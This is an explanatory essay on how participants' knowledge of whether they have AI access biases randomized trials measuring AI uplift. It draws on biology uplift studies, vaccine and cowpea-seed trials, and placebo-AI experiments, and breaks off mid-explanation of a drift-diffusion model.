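# Bias from knowing who has AI in trials of expert performance

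## Why participants in AI-access trials know their group

A trial of AI access measures how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task by comparing participants who can use the system with participants who can't. Participants will almost certainly know which group they are in, because they can tell whether they have the system. Knowing this may lead them to work harder, give up sooner, or trust their answers too much. The measured benefit of AI then includes the effect of that knowledge, which can make the benefit look larger or smaller than it is.

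### The parts of a trial

*Uplift* is how much access to AI changes people's performance on a task, relative to a stated comparison. Researchers usually measure it with a randomized controlled trial. They randomly assign participants to an AI group, which works with the AI under study, or a control group, which works under the comparison condition, often the internet without AI. Both groups attempt the same task, and the uplift is the difference (sometimes the ratio) between their scores.

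In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed this plan on an unusually large scale. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the control group. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, each participant worked alone on five laboratory tasks that model parts of a virology workflow. The AI group could use the internet and the current chatbots of three leading companies. The control group could use only the internet, with firewalls blocking every AI tool the organisers knew of, including the AI summaries on search pages.

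Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, so the main measure showed no detectable uplift, although the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The quality of the models may partly explain the lack of uplift. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave wrong advice, while models from 2026 did better.

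An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows what the control group could use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used internet-only control groups in its planning trials because the internet is the most accessible alternative to AI. A control group with a human expert on call, or with last year's chatbot, would produce a different uplift for the same model.

### Why trained scientists take part

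A trial with beginners can only show how AI affects beginners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the model, describes two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background to produce known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. A trial that studies the higher threshold needs participants who are already competent, because it measures how far above their own level they can perform with the model's help.

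Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview describes one such exercise, in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The scoring rubric listed 18 errors, each fatal to the procedure. Participants using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and those using an older model made 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better protocols than the six-person control group, which had only the internet.

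Decisions about releasing models rest partly on results like these. Anthropic bases its threshold judgements on automated tests, uplift trials and red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help. In September 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher threshold, but restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology capabilities anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same judgement and similar safeguards. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, concluded that most of the Mythos 5.1 decision depends on what happened when people worked with the model in red teaming. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models and that laws in New York and California require companies to report safety evaluations publicly.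 A biased trial could understate uplift and leave a dangerous model with weak safeguards, or overstate it and keep a useful model from working biologists.

Another exercise with Mythos 5.1 shows why a control group is worth the effort. Anthropic's partner paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in using language models, and the teams devised a strategy to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Afterwards, seven of the nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. Nobody had tried it without the model, so the rating reflects only what the participants believed, and they knew they had the AI.

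### Who can be blinded and who cannot

Blinding means keeping a person from knowing who was assigned to which group. It is done separately for each role in a trial, and Hong and colleagues used it extensively. Their database concealed the assignments from study staff, and participants went by pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf". Two couriers who knew the assignments collected the laboratory samples but had no part in the design, grading or analysis. Staff then mixed samples from both groups into batches so that graders could not infer a sample's group from when it arrived. The analysts wrote their statistical plan and code before they learned who had been in which group.

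The team did not blind the participants because it considered this infeasible. Participants could tell which group they were in by whether their laptop let them use a chatbot. Other features of the trial made the assignment even more obvious. The two groups worked in separate spaces, and everyone had agreed in advance to random assignment and completed four hours of training in the use of language models before it took place. The training was meant to give all participants the same familiarity with AI, but it also meant that 76 people learned to write prompts and then spent eight weeks behind a firewall that blocked chatbots. Between the second week and the eighth, the control group's belief that AI would have helped them grew stronger, while the AI group's belief that it was helping them weakened.

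Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also could not blind participants in their study of computer-based biology problems, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They warn that this may have biased their estimates. Their reason for not blinding participants is that "no placebo for LLM treatment exists", though other researchers have experimented with sham AI tools. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI from one task to the next, so they could not have missed the difference. The team did blind the later analysis of written answers, using automated annotators that had no information about whether the participant had AI.

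Blinding graders and analysts is still worthwhile because a grader who knows that a plan came from the AI group may read it more generously. But it protects only against bias in the grading. If a control participant skips her breaks to keep up with the AI group, her extra work affects the sample before the grader sees it, and an accurate score will reflect that work. Blinding is also harder when grading requires judgement. An instrument's count of living cells doesn't depend on a grader's judgement, but the biologists in Anthropic's trial produced written protocols, whose prose may carry traces of a chatbot that let an experienced grader guess which group wrote them.

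People who run these studies regard the problem as unsolved. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and interviewed the 16 who agreed. The interviewees had worked on 16 distinct studies, six of them focused on biology, with between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants. The team identified nine methodological challenges from the interviews, including expectancy effects. Using AI is an explicit and central part of the task, so blinding participants is often infeasible, and the results may reflect what people expect of AI as well as what it can do. The team also graded each challenge by how well existing remedies work, and placed this one in the middle category, for problems that other fields know well but whose standard remedies are inadequate in trials of language models. They consider blinding the graders or the analysts a partial remedy. They argue that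 whether expectation is a distortion to remove or a part of realistic AI use depends on how the results will be interpreted.

Sixteen interviews can show that practitioners worry about blinding, and why, but not how large the bias is. The interviewees were mostly American and male, only one worked at an AI company, and the team found them partly through referrals. The interview study is also not wholly independent of the laboratory trial, because Shen Zhou Hong and Xavier Roberts-Gaal are authors of both.

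### What random assignment secures

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, on average, at the start of the trial. It balances any trait that might affect the score, including laboratory skill, stubbornness and dislike of AI, even if nobody measures it. This balance is more reliable in large trials than in small ones. Hong and colleagues could check that their groups of 77 and 76 were well balanced in education and experience. In a control group of six, one unusually able biologist's score counts for a sixth of the average.

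Randomization cannot keep the groups alike once participants learn their assignment. The groups then differ both in whether they have AI and in knowing whether they have it. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds 10 points to a score when both groups work equally hard. If control participants get discouraged and score 4 points lower, the measured uplift will be 14 points. If they instead work harder to show they can manage without AI and score 4 points higher, the measured uplift will be 6 points. These errors can occur even when the random assignment is flawless, and recruiting more people would not remove them, because a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance.

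How large such shifts can be depends partly on what participants stand to gain. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. Most of the people who worked on the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues earned an hourly wage with no reward for performance, which the team cites as a reason to believe that the control participants did not cheat. That is a reasonable argument about cheating, but the same terms let each participant decide how hard to try, which gives their mood about the assignment more influence on the score.

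### Why experts differ from novices

The novices in the laboratory trial had no established way of using AI for laboratory work, so the firewall took away little that they were used to. Many scientists, however, already use AI routinely. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists in *AI in Science* and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day. Respondents reported that it saves them almost seven hours a week on average. When a trial assigns regular users to work without AI, it takes away one of their usual tools, and the control group no longer represents normal practice. Its members also have to return to ways of working that they may not have used for a year or more.

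Some software developers dislike working without AI enough to turn down a trial that might require it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a significant increase in developers who declined to join its new experiment on how much AI speeds up programming because they did not wish to work without AI. METR believes this probably made its estimate of the speedup too low, which would make sense if the developers who gain most from AI are the ones who decline. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered for other reasons. Randomization does not correct for these refusals, because they happen before anyone is assigned to a group. Some of the developers who do enrol presumably also dislike working without AI, though less strongly, and will still feel that way in the control group.

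Experts also arrive with firm opinions about AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) surveyed academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and 98% of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. ChatGPT users were likely to be enthusiastic, but a trial that advertises for scientists to work with AI may well attract similar people. Other scientists distrust AI and worry about fabricated results or about researchers overestimating their own understanding. Either attitude can affect how participants work once they know their group.

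Pride can also affect how experts work in a trial. A biologist with a doctorate may see a contest between unaided colleagues and colleagues with AI as a test of whether her training still counts, and may change how hard she works in response. An undergraduate who has never used a pipette has no such stake in whether a chatbot is better at planning experiments. Trials usually include few experts because experts are expensive. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had recruited law students to study legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. In a group of six or ten, a change of attitude in two people is enough to change the result.

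### How the knowledge can change the result

Participants' knowledge of their group can affect the measured uplift in four ways. An *expectancy effect* is a change in performance caused by expecting one's assigned condition to help or hurt. *Misplaced confidence* is overestimating how much AI improves one's work, which changes how much a person checks, how far she relies on the tool and what risks she takes. *Compensatory rivalry*, also known as the John Henry effect, is extra effort by control participants to match or beat the treatment group, which makes uplift look smaller. *Resentful demoralization* occurs when control participants reduce their effort or withdraw because they were denied the treatment, and the reduced effort makes uplift look larger.

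Three other problems, distinct from these mechanisms, can arise in the same trials. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and try to please them, a new tool may hold their interest only while it is new, and control participants may secretly use AI. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that secret use is a particular hazard in this field, because control participants can easily get access to a chatbot, whereas patients refused an experimental drug can seldom get it elsewhere. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI tools for help with the study, and leaving them out of the analysis changed none of the conclusions.

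## Which effect the trial is meant to measure

How far rivalry or discouragement has biased a trial's result depends on which effect the trial was meant to estimate. Statisticians call this effect the *estimand*, and defining it exactly means stating what is being tested, what it is compared with, and for whom. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, defines these trials as measuring the causal effect of AI access or use on an outcome. That definition fits both the effect of the AI's assistance alone and the effect of the assistance together with the user's enthusiasm at having it, and the two may differ.

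### Tool and awareness

Vaccine researchers have a similar problem, because people who know they are vaccinated may take more risks. Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski (2023), in *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination*, treat each person's outcome as depending on both the treatment and what the person is told about it, which can be "you are vaccinated", "you are not", or nothing. A blinded trial compares vaccine with placebo among people who aren't told which they received, while an open trial compares people who know they are vaccinated with people who know they are not. Both comparisons measure a causal effect of the same vaccine, but the effects can differ in size.

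*RCTs, Awareness, and Assignment Effects* (Hnilo, 2026) replaces the message with a broader "awareness state", which covers whether people know they are in a study, know their own and others' group, and understand how the researchers chose the groups.

The same approach works for AI. Write Y(tool, awareness) for the average score of people with a given tool and a given awareness. The tool is 1 for people who have the AI and 0 for people who don't. Awareness is "AI" for people who know they are in the AI group, "control" for people who know they are in the control group, and "neutral" for people who work as they would if nobody had assigned them to anything. Three differences matter:

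- tool effect = Y(1, neutral) − Y(0, neutral)
- awareness effect in the AI group = Y(1, AI) − Y(1, neutral)
- awareness effect in the control group = Y(0, control) − Y(0, neutral)

An AI-access trial yields only two averages, Y(1, AI) and Y(0, control), and the measured difference is the gap between them. Adding and subtracting the two neutral averages, then regrouping, gives:

**measured difference = tool effect + awareness effect in the AI group − awareness effect in the control group**

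The measured difference is the AI group's performance minus the control group's. Rivalry therefore shrinks it by raising the control group's performance, and demoralization enlarges it by lowering that performance. If awareness changed performance by the same amount in both groups, the two effects would cancel.

Blinding is meant to cancel the effects of belief by giving both groups the same belief about their treatment, but it doesn't produce a neutral state. *Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour* (2026) treats blinded participants as uncertain whether they are protected, and uncertain people may behave differently from people who know either way. In the numerical study *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, bias from beliefs about treatment could be largest when blinding had failed, and it grew with the severity of the failure.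 Blinding fails completely in AI-access trials because participants know whether they have AI.

### A worked example

Suppose participants write a plan that graders score out of 100. With no tool and no reaction to their assignment, they average 50. The tool adds 10. People in the AI group expect to do well, and the expectation adds another 3, so they average 63. The measured difference then depends on how the control group takes the news. (The numbers are invented.)

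| Reaction in the control group | AI group | Control group | Measured difference | Error against the tool effect of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 50 | 13 | +3 |
| Rivalry adds 4 | 63 | 54 | 9 | −1 |
| Demoralization removes 6 | 63 | 44 | 19 | +9 |
| Half react each way | 63 | 49 | 14 | +4 |

With rivalry, the result is almost right because two errors nearly cancel. Expectancy raises it by 3 points and rivalry lowers it by 4. A small net bias therefore doesn't show that participants were unaffected by knowing their assignment. If half the controls respond with rivalry and half with demoralization, their average falls by only one point, although each control's score has risen by 4 or fallen by 6. The only trace might be a wider spread of scores. Reporting a ratio instead of a difference doesn't remove the bias. The tool alone multiplies the score by 1.2 (60 against 50), but a trial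 would show 1.17 with rivalry and 1.43 with demoralization.

The signs flip when a lower number is better, as with completion time or a count of errors. Suppose the plan takes 10 hours without the tool, the tool saves 2 hours, and expectation saves the AI group another half hour, so it finishes in 7.5. If rivalry saves the control group an hour, that is now a *negative* awareness effect. The controls take 9 hours, and the measured saving is 1.5 hours instead of 2. If the controls are demoralized and take 11.5 hours, the measured saving is 4. As before, rivalry makes the benefit of AI look smaller and demoralization makes it look larger.

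When a trial measures time rather than scores, however, demoralization can make AI look less useful. A demoralized participant without AI may stop caring and hand in a poor plan after 8 hours, which reduces the measured saving to half an hour. Readers can tell which way demoralization biases such a trial only if it sets a standard of quality or records quality as well as time.

### When belief and tool interact

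The equation holds by arithmetic, whatever participants do. But researchers may try to estimate its terms, for example by measuring an expectancy effect in people without the AI and subtracting it from the AI group's score. They then assume that the effects add, so that a given belief changes the score by the same number of points with the tool as without it. In Hnilo's formal statement of this condition, an outcome is the sum of three parts, which depend on treatment alone, awareness alone, and the combination of the two. Treatment and awareness are separable only if the third part is always zero. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014), in *In randomization we trust*, argue that additivity is a doubtful assumption in trials of behavioural interventions, but their discussion article doesn't test it.

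Economists have worked on this under the heading of effort. In *Selective Trials* (Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg, 2012), the starting point is that participants' unobserved effort can strongly affect outcomes. The proposed remedy is a trial in which people can raise or lower their own chance of treatment at some cost to themselves, which reveals how much they expect from it. A later paper, *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects* (Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues, 2015), writes the outcome as:

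outcome = baseline + treatment effect + behaviour effect + interaction effect

The interaction effect appears only in people who both receive the treatment and change their behaviour. The paper's example is an imaginary antidepressant that works by easing social anxiety, and so helps only patients who go out and see people. If patients think they have a 50% chance of getting the drug, they may stay at home, and the drug would then appear to do nothing in a blinded trial. If they think the chance is 75%, more of them might go out, and the drug would appear to work.

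Chassang and colleagues count the interaction as part of the treatment's effect, because nobody can have it without the treatment. They exclude the pure behaviour effect, which a patient could get by changing habits alone. In the worked example, suppose 1 of the 3 expectancy points comes from longer hours, which would help anyone, and 2 come from more persistent questioning of the AI, which helps only people who have it. The tool then adds 10 points for people in the neutral state and 12 for people who believe in it, so the tool effect is no longer a single number. By this accounting, 12 of the AI group's 13 extra points are due to the AI.

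Real drugs may differ in this respect. The same paper pooled six antidepressant trials in which patients knew their chance of getting the drug, either 50% or between 65% and 70%. Patients with the better odds were less likely to drop out, whether or not they were taking the drug. For paroxetine, neither the drug nor the better odds had a detectable effect alone, but together they lowered depression by a further 3.4 points on a 40-point scale. For imipramine, the drug lowered depression by 2.9 points and the better odds lowered it by 5.1, with no detectable interaction. Nobody had randomized patients between the trials, and the only paroxetine trial with even odds had enrolled people with milder depression. Adjusting for severity left the interaction at about 3 points. The evidence is only suggestive, as the paper stresses, but it is enough reason to check whether the effects are additive.

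Chassang and colleagues propose a two-by-two blind trial to check whether a change in behavior helps on its own or only alongside the treatment. The trial randomly assigns participants high or low odds of treatment, tells them the odds, and then gives or withholds the treatment without telling them whether they got it. An ordinary AI-access trial can't do this because everyone's odds are, in effect, zero or one. Nobody in it works without AI while believing they have it, so the trial can't separate the effect of working extra hours, which would help anyone, from the effect of questioning the AI, which requires access to it.

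### The case for counting expectation

Some of what blinding would remove may be worth keeping. Paskov and colleagues' choice between treating expectation as a distortion and treating it as part of realistic use rests on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. The purpose of measuring uplift is to predict what people will achieve once they have the AI.
2. People who have the AI will know that they have it.
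3. The knowledge will change how they work, much as it changed how the AI group worked.
4. The change is therefore part of the effect, and removing it would make the prediction worse.

Vaccine researchers reason similarly. *Nonparametric bounds for vaccine effects in randomized trials* (2025) notes that policymakers may want to compare the infection risks if everyone were vaccinated with the risks if nobody were, with people aware of their status in both cases. This comparison reflects a real vaccination programme, where people know whether they have been vaccinated.

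The second premise is hard to dispute, and the third is plausible for at least some reactions. But the conclusion concerns only the AI group. In the worked example, it justifies 13, the gap between people who have AI and know it (63) and people working normally without it (50). It doesn't justify 9 or 19, which would need the further premise that people without AI outside the trial react as the control group did.

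The control group's rivalry and resentment mostly don't belong in the effect the trial is meant to measure. The natural comparison for a scientist using a new model is the same scientist a year earlier, before the model existed. She didn't have it then, but nobody had randomly assigned it to a colleague and asked her to carry on without it. A control participant knows that she was denied the model, as well as that she lacks it, and her rivalry or resentment comes largely from being denied it.

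Hnilo's field experiment in India tests this asymmetry about as directly as any study has. The treatment was a soil test with tailored fertilizer advice. In some villages, farmers watched organisers draw balls from a bag in a public lottery to decide who would get it. In others, they heard that a computer had chosen. In a third group of villages everyone got the treatment, and in a fourth nobody got it or had heard of it. Farmers received the results about a month after the announcement.

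Treated farmers behaved the same whether they were chosen by public lottery or by computer, and the same as farmers in villages where everyone was treated. Control farmers who had lost the public lottery changed their farm practices, inputs and handling of money before anyone had received any results, compared with farmers in villages without the programme. Control farmers assigned by computer farmed much like those in villages without the programme, though they differed in some attitudes. The measured effect of the soil test was negative with the lottery and zero with the computer.

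So the treated farmers' reaction would also have occurred if everyone had the treatment, but the controls' reaction would not have occurred if nobody had it. One agricultural programme can't show whether the same is true in laboratories, and Hnilo could not identify why the controls behaved as they did. The treatment and assignment effects passed Hnilo's tests for separability, but effects that aren't separable can also pass, and a reaction confined to one group looks more like an interaction between the two.

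### Objections from both sides

Outside trials, some people lack AI while their rivals have it. A biologist without access to Mythos 5.1's restricted capabilities, for example, may know that a competing laboratory has access. If the estimand is the advantage of laboratories with access over those without it, the effort she makes to compete belongs in the comparison. But control participants in a trial may not respond as she does, because they have a fixed task, a firewall and perhaps a bonus, while she has months to respond, can switch to another tool or problem, and has her career at stake. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually wants a different comparison, with a world in which nobody has the model yet.

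The AI group's reaction may not carry over intact outside the trial either. Aldashev, Kirchsteiger and Sebald (2017), in *Assignment Procedure Biases in Randomised Policy Experiments*, model participants who work harder when they feel well treated and less hard when they feel badly treated. Success is effort multiplied by its productivity, which is 1 for treated people and ½ for the rest, and each person's payoff, before any reciprocity, is success minus the square of effort. People who care only about this payoff choose effort ½ with the treatment and ¼ without it. A useful tool therefore raises effort even when nobody has feelings about the assignment, and that increase would persist outside the trial. Reciprocity then lifts the treated above ½, because they were chosen when others weren't, and pushes the controls below ¼. Both shifts would disappear if everyone got the treatment.

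On this account, some of the 3 expectancy points come from having AI and some from having been picked. The right figure for general use would then lie between 10 and 13. The model also implies that an open, credible lottery causes less bias than a private selection, though the lottery can reverse the bias's direction. That fits poorly with Hnilo's control farmers, who reacted more strongly to the public lottery. But those farmers took up more of the new practices after the treated farmers received their results, which looks more like an attempt to keep up than like withdrawal, and the model doesn't account for such attempts.

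Participants' expectations during a trial can also be out of date or wrong. People who sign up for a study of AI may expect more of it than they will after a year's use, and participants in Hong and colleagues' AI group lost some of their faith in it within weeks. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people fail to distinguish how well users perform with AI today from how well they would perform a few years after a launch, once they had become much better at using it. An expectancy effect measured now is relevant to current performance but may be a poor guide to later performance.

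Finally, a developer may use an uplift figure to find out whether a new model is more capable than the last one, rather than to predict how much it will help users. If any well-advertised chatbot would have produced the same 3-point gain from enthusiasm, that gain isn't evidence about the new model, and the developer needs the 10-point figure (or the 12-point figure, if part of the enthusiasm helps only when the tool is capable). Paskov and colleagues make a similar distinction. They regard failed blinding as a threat to internal validity (the soundness of the causal claim) when a result is supposed to isolate what the model can do, and to external validity (how well the findings transfer) when researchers compare results across studies that framed AI differently or recruited different people.

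### One seed, two trials

Few experiments have measured a treatment both openly and blind in the same population. Bulte, Beekman and colleagues did so with cowpea seed in the Morogoro region of Tanzania (*Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, 2014). They randomly divided 583 farming households into four groups. Two groups received modern or traditional seed and knew which. The other two received modern or traditional seed in closed paper bags and were told only that it could be one or the other. The staff who gave them the bags didn't know the type either. Modern seed came dusted with a purple pesticide powder, so the team dusted the traditional seed as well. When they received the seed, 96% of the farmers in the blind trial said they couldn't tell which type they had.

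| | Modern seed | Traditional seed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open trial, average harvest | 9.9 kg | 7.2 kg | 2.6 kg (p = 0.05) |
| Double-blind trial, average harvest | 9.9 kg | 9.4 kg | 0.5 kg (p = 0.72) |

In the open trial, the modern seed yielded 36% more than the traditional seed. In the blind trial the advantage was about 5%, too small to distinguish from chance. Farmers who knew they had traditional seed had planted it on smaller plots, averaging 284 square metres against about 345 for everyone else, and farmers who knew they had modern seed had more often given it good soil. Most of the yield gap remained after adjusting for plot size, soil, labour and chemicals, and Bulte and colleagues attributed it to effort that their surveys hadn't captured. Recording hours worked may therefore not be enough to correct for differences in effort in an AI trial.

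They concluded that the open trial's whole effect came from farmers' behaviour. In their model, which has the same form as that of Chassang and colleagues, the true impact is the direct effect of the seed plus the interaction. The open trial overstates this because it also includes effort that farmers could have made with any seed, at the expense of their other work. The blind trial understates it because farmers who are unsure of their seed don't take full advantage of it. The true value lies between the two estimates if better seed makes effort more worthwhile. If better seed instead lets farmers relax, as a drought-resistant variety might, the true value need not lie between them. AI can likewise make its users' effort more worthwhile or let them relax.

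In *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*, on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, the economist Berk Özler objected to a 2012 draft of the study. Özler argued that no government would hand out seed without telling farmers what it was, so the open trial gives the estimate that a policymaker needs, and it is a mistake to call it biased. Özler also doubted the blinding, because local farmers recognized purple powder as a sign of modern seed and might have assumed that they had been given it.

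Much of this dispute depends on which harvest counts as normal. If it is the 9.4 kg from traditional seed in the blind trial, then farmers who knew they had modern seed behaved normally, farmers who knew they had traditional seed harvested 2.2 kg less than they could have, and that shortfall accounts for nearly all of the open trial's result. By the argument about asymmetry, a policymaker should discount that result. If the control group's 7.2 kg is normal, because farmers generally know when they are sowing ordinary seed, then the control group behaved normally and the hope of modern seed raised everyone else's harvests. In that case, if the seed itself adds 0.5 kg, the remaining 2.1 kg is an awareness effect in the treated group, and Özler can say that it will recur whenever the government distributes the seed.

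A few details favour 7.2 kg as the normal harvest. The powder may have raised hopes throughout the blind trial. Farmers with modern seed did equally well whether or not they knew what it was. This puzzled Bulte and colleagues, since unsure farmers should have tried less hard. They suggested that taking part in the blind trial may have felt much like being given the modern seed. But Bulte and colleagues have a good argument against the claim that the extra effort would recur. Of the farmers given modern seed, 58% said the harvest was no better than the previous year's, and the team expected such farmers to put less into the crop next time.

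The gap between the two traditional-seed groups depends on how missing harvests are treated. The team had no harvest measurement for 260 of the 583 households, mostly because the farmers never planted the seed. Özler argued that failing to plant is itself a result and should count as a harvest of zero. When the draft's figures are recalculated that way, both groups average 3.5 kg. Bulte and colleagues ran a similar check on the final data for the published version. The open trial still showed a significant benefit and the blind trial still didn't, but the gap between the traditional-seed groups shrank to 17% and was no longer statistically significant. Even in the main analysis, the p-value for that gap was 0.06. The study is a good demonstration that knowing one's assignment *could* account for a large measured effect, but it is weak evidence that it usually does.

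An AI-access trial normally has only the open half of this design. It can produce the equivalent of the 9.9 and 7.2 kg harvests, but it has no blind groups to compare them with. Even the Tanzanian trial, which had both halves, did not include farmers who sowed their usual seed and had never heard of the experiment. Their harvest would have shown which of the measured harvests was normal.

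## Expectancy effects in the group with AI

A participant who learns that she is in the AI group will usually expect to do well, and an expectancy effect occurs if that expectation changes her performance. This is only one part of the AI group's awareness effect. Another is pleasure at having been picked, which could make someone work harder even if she had no opinion about AI. When people do worse because they expect to, psychologists call it a *nocebo* effect, the reverse of a placebo effect.

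An expectancy effect and the tool effect differ in what causes the improvement. If a biologist's plan gets better because the chatbot pointed out a step she had forgotten, the improvement is due to the tool effect and would have happened whatever she expected. It is an expectancy effect if she found the gap herself because she felt hopeful and stayed an extra hour.

People who expect help also tend to rate their own work more highly, which is only optimism if the work is no better. Schwarz and Büchel (2015), in *Cognition and the Placebo Effect*, led participants to believe that certain tones would improve or impair their performance on an attention test. This belief changed how well participants thought they had done but not how well they did. The introduction to *Open-label placebo treatment does not enhance cognitive abilities in healthy volunteers* describes the same result for a placebo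 nasal spray. A trial that asks participants how much the AI helped them will pick up this optimism, but scoring their work avoids the problem because it measures only real changes in performance.

### How an expectation could change a score

Experts who expect AI to help them might perform better partly because they persist longer. Draganich (2014) cites experiments in which people who wrongly believed they had taken caffeine did more muscle work, and in which well-trained cyclists performed better. A scientist who expects to succeed might similarly repeat a failed step or read one more paper. But having a real AI may reduce persistence, since *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people persisted less on later problems after losing access to an assistant.

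Expecting help might also calm people. The psychologists Ulrich Weger and Stephen Loughnan gave 40 undergraduates a 20-question general knowledge test and led some of them to believe that a hidden process had primed them with the answers. Those students scored higher than the others. According to Pacific Standard's *Placebo Effect Produces Higher Test Scores*, Weger and Loughnan think a false belief like this helps people relax. The British Psychological Society cautioned that the sample was small, that nobody knew how the effect worked and that other researchers needed to replicate it.

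A third possibility is that experts with AI pay closer attention. In another study that Draganich cites, sleep-deprived people who took placebo caffeine had fewer lapses and reacted faster on a vigilance test.

Finally, a participant who believes an AI is helping her may settle on an answer sooner. She may also take bigger risks, as 27 people did in a card game when they believed an AI was enhancing their abilities, according to HIIT's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*. Answering sooner saves time but can reduce accuracy, so it may make AI look better in a trial that measures speed and worse in one that counts errors.

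### Experiments with an AI that doesn't exist

The most direct way to study these effects is to tell people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) did this with word puzzles. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) used a letter recognition test. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), the newest of these experiments, used an ordinary computer mouse.

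| Experiment | People analysed | Measure | Believed AI was helping | Believed it was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first | 255 | Puzzles solved | 71.1% and 67.6% (two versions) | 70.6% |
| Kosch and colleagues, second | 75 | Puzzles solved | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| Kloft and colleagues | 58 | Correct answers | 90.1% | 89.4% |
| Kloft and colleagues | 58 | Response time | 604 ms | 611 ms |
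| von Felten and colleagues | 28 | Pointing performance | 5.57 and 5.60 bits/s (two versions) | 5.54 bits/s |

Nobody in these experiments had a working AI, so each comparison is between Y(0, believes the AI is on) and Y(0, believes it is off). Any difference must come from belief. The comparison misses effects of belief that require a working AI, such as questioning a chatbot more persistently. It also has no neutral condition, so if people try less hard when told the AI is off, the gap will look like a benefit of believing it is on.

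### Word puzzles

For their first experiment, Kosch and colleagues recruited 369 people online to unscramble English words, with a limit of 45 seconds per word. One group read that an AI would use their webcam to judge their stress from their pulse and facial expressions, and would choose puzzles to suit them. A second group read that the system would respond to their mistakes. The control group read that it would get no such support. In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order. The team then excluded people who had misunderstood the instructions or solved almost nothing, which left 255.

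The description of a system that responds to mistakes raised people's expectations, but the webcam description had no clear effect. Average performance did not differ significantly between the groups, and the webcam group solved slightly fewer puzzles than the control group.

The second experiment was a better test because each person worked under both conditions, solving 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. Half started with one condition and half with the other. Of 100 recruits, 75 remained in the analysis. They expected to solve about three more puzzles with the AI (24.4 against 21.1) but solved about 0.2 more.

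Kosch and colleagues calculated that this result favoured no difference over some difference by 7.7 to 1. That is decent evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Their test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5 percentage points worse with the imaginary AI to 6 points better, which includes the 3-point expectancy effect in the earlier worked example.

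Yet in the first experiment, people with higher expectations tended to solve more puzzles, with a correlation of 0.25 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the second, people who expected a bigger advantage from the AI tended to show a bigger advantage, with a correlation of 0.28. Kosch and colleagues treat these correlations as partial support for an effect of expectations on performance.

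The researchers randomly assigned the descriptions, not the expectations, so a correlation between expectations and scores is weaker evidence than a difference between the randomized conditions. Someone good at word puzzles has reason to expect a high score and will get one with or without a placebo effect. In the first experiment, the correlation was stronger in the webcam group (0.40) than in the control group (0.12), as one would predict if belief in the AI mattered. But with about 80 people in each group, the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

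The second experiment's correlation is harder to dismiss, because comparing each person with herself removes differences in general puzzle skill. But participants gave their second prediction after finishing the first 40 puzzles. Those who felt they were improving or getting tired would expect to do better or worse in the second half, and would probably be right. That would produce a correlation between expected and actual differences even if belief in the AI had no effect.

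### A sham AI switched on and off

Kloft and colleagues found a very small effect on average performance. Their participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and then chose which of two similar letters it had been, such as E or F. Each person did this 400 times with electrodes on two fingers. For half the trials, the screen indicated that an AI system was adapting the pace of the task to the person's stress, and for the other half, that the AI was inactive. The pace actually varied at random throughout.

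The team analysed the responses with a *drift-diffusion model*, which treats a quick choice as a gradual build-up of evidence. Imagine a marker that starts midway between two lines, one for E and one for F. Noisy evidence from the glimpse of the letter nudges the marker back and forth, and the person answers when it reaches a line. The model describes this process with three numbers:

- The *drift rate* is how fast the evidence moves the marker towards the correct line. A higher rate makes answers both faster and more accurate.
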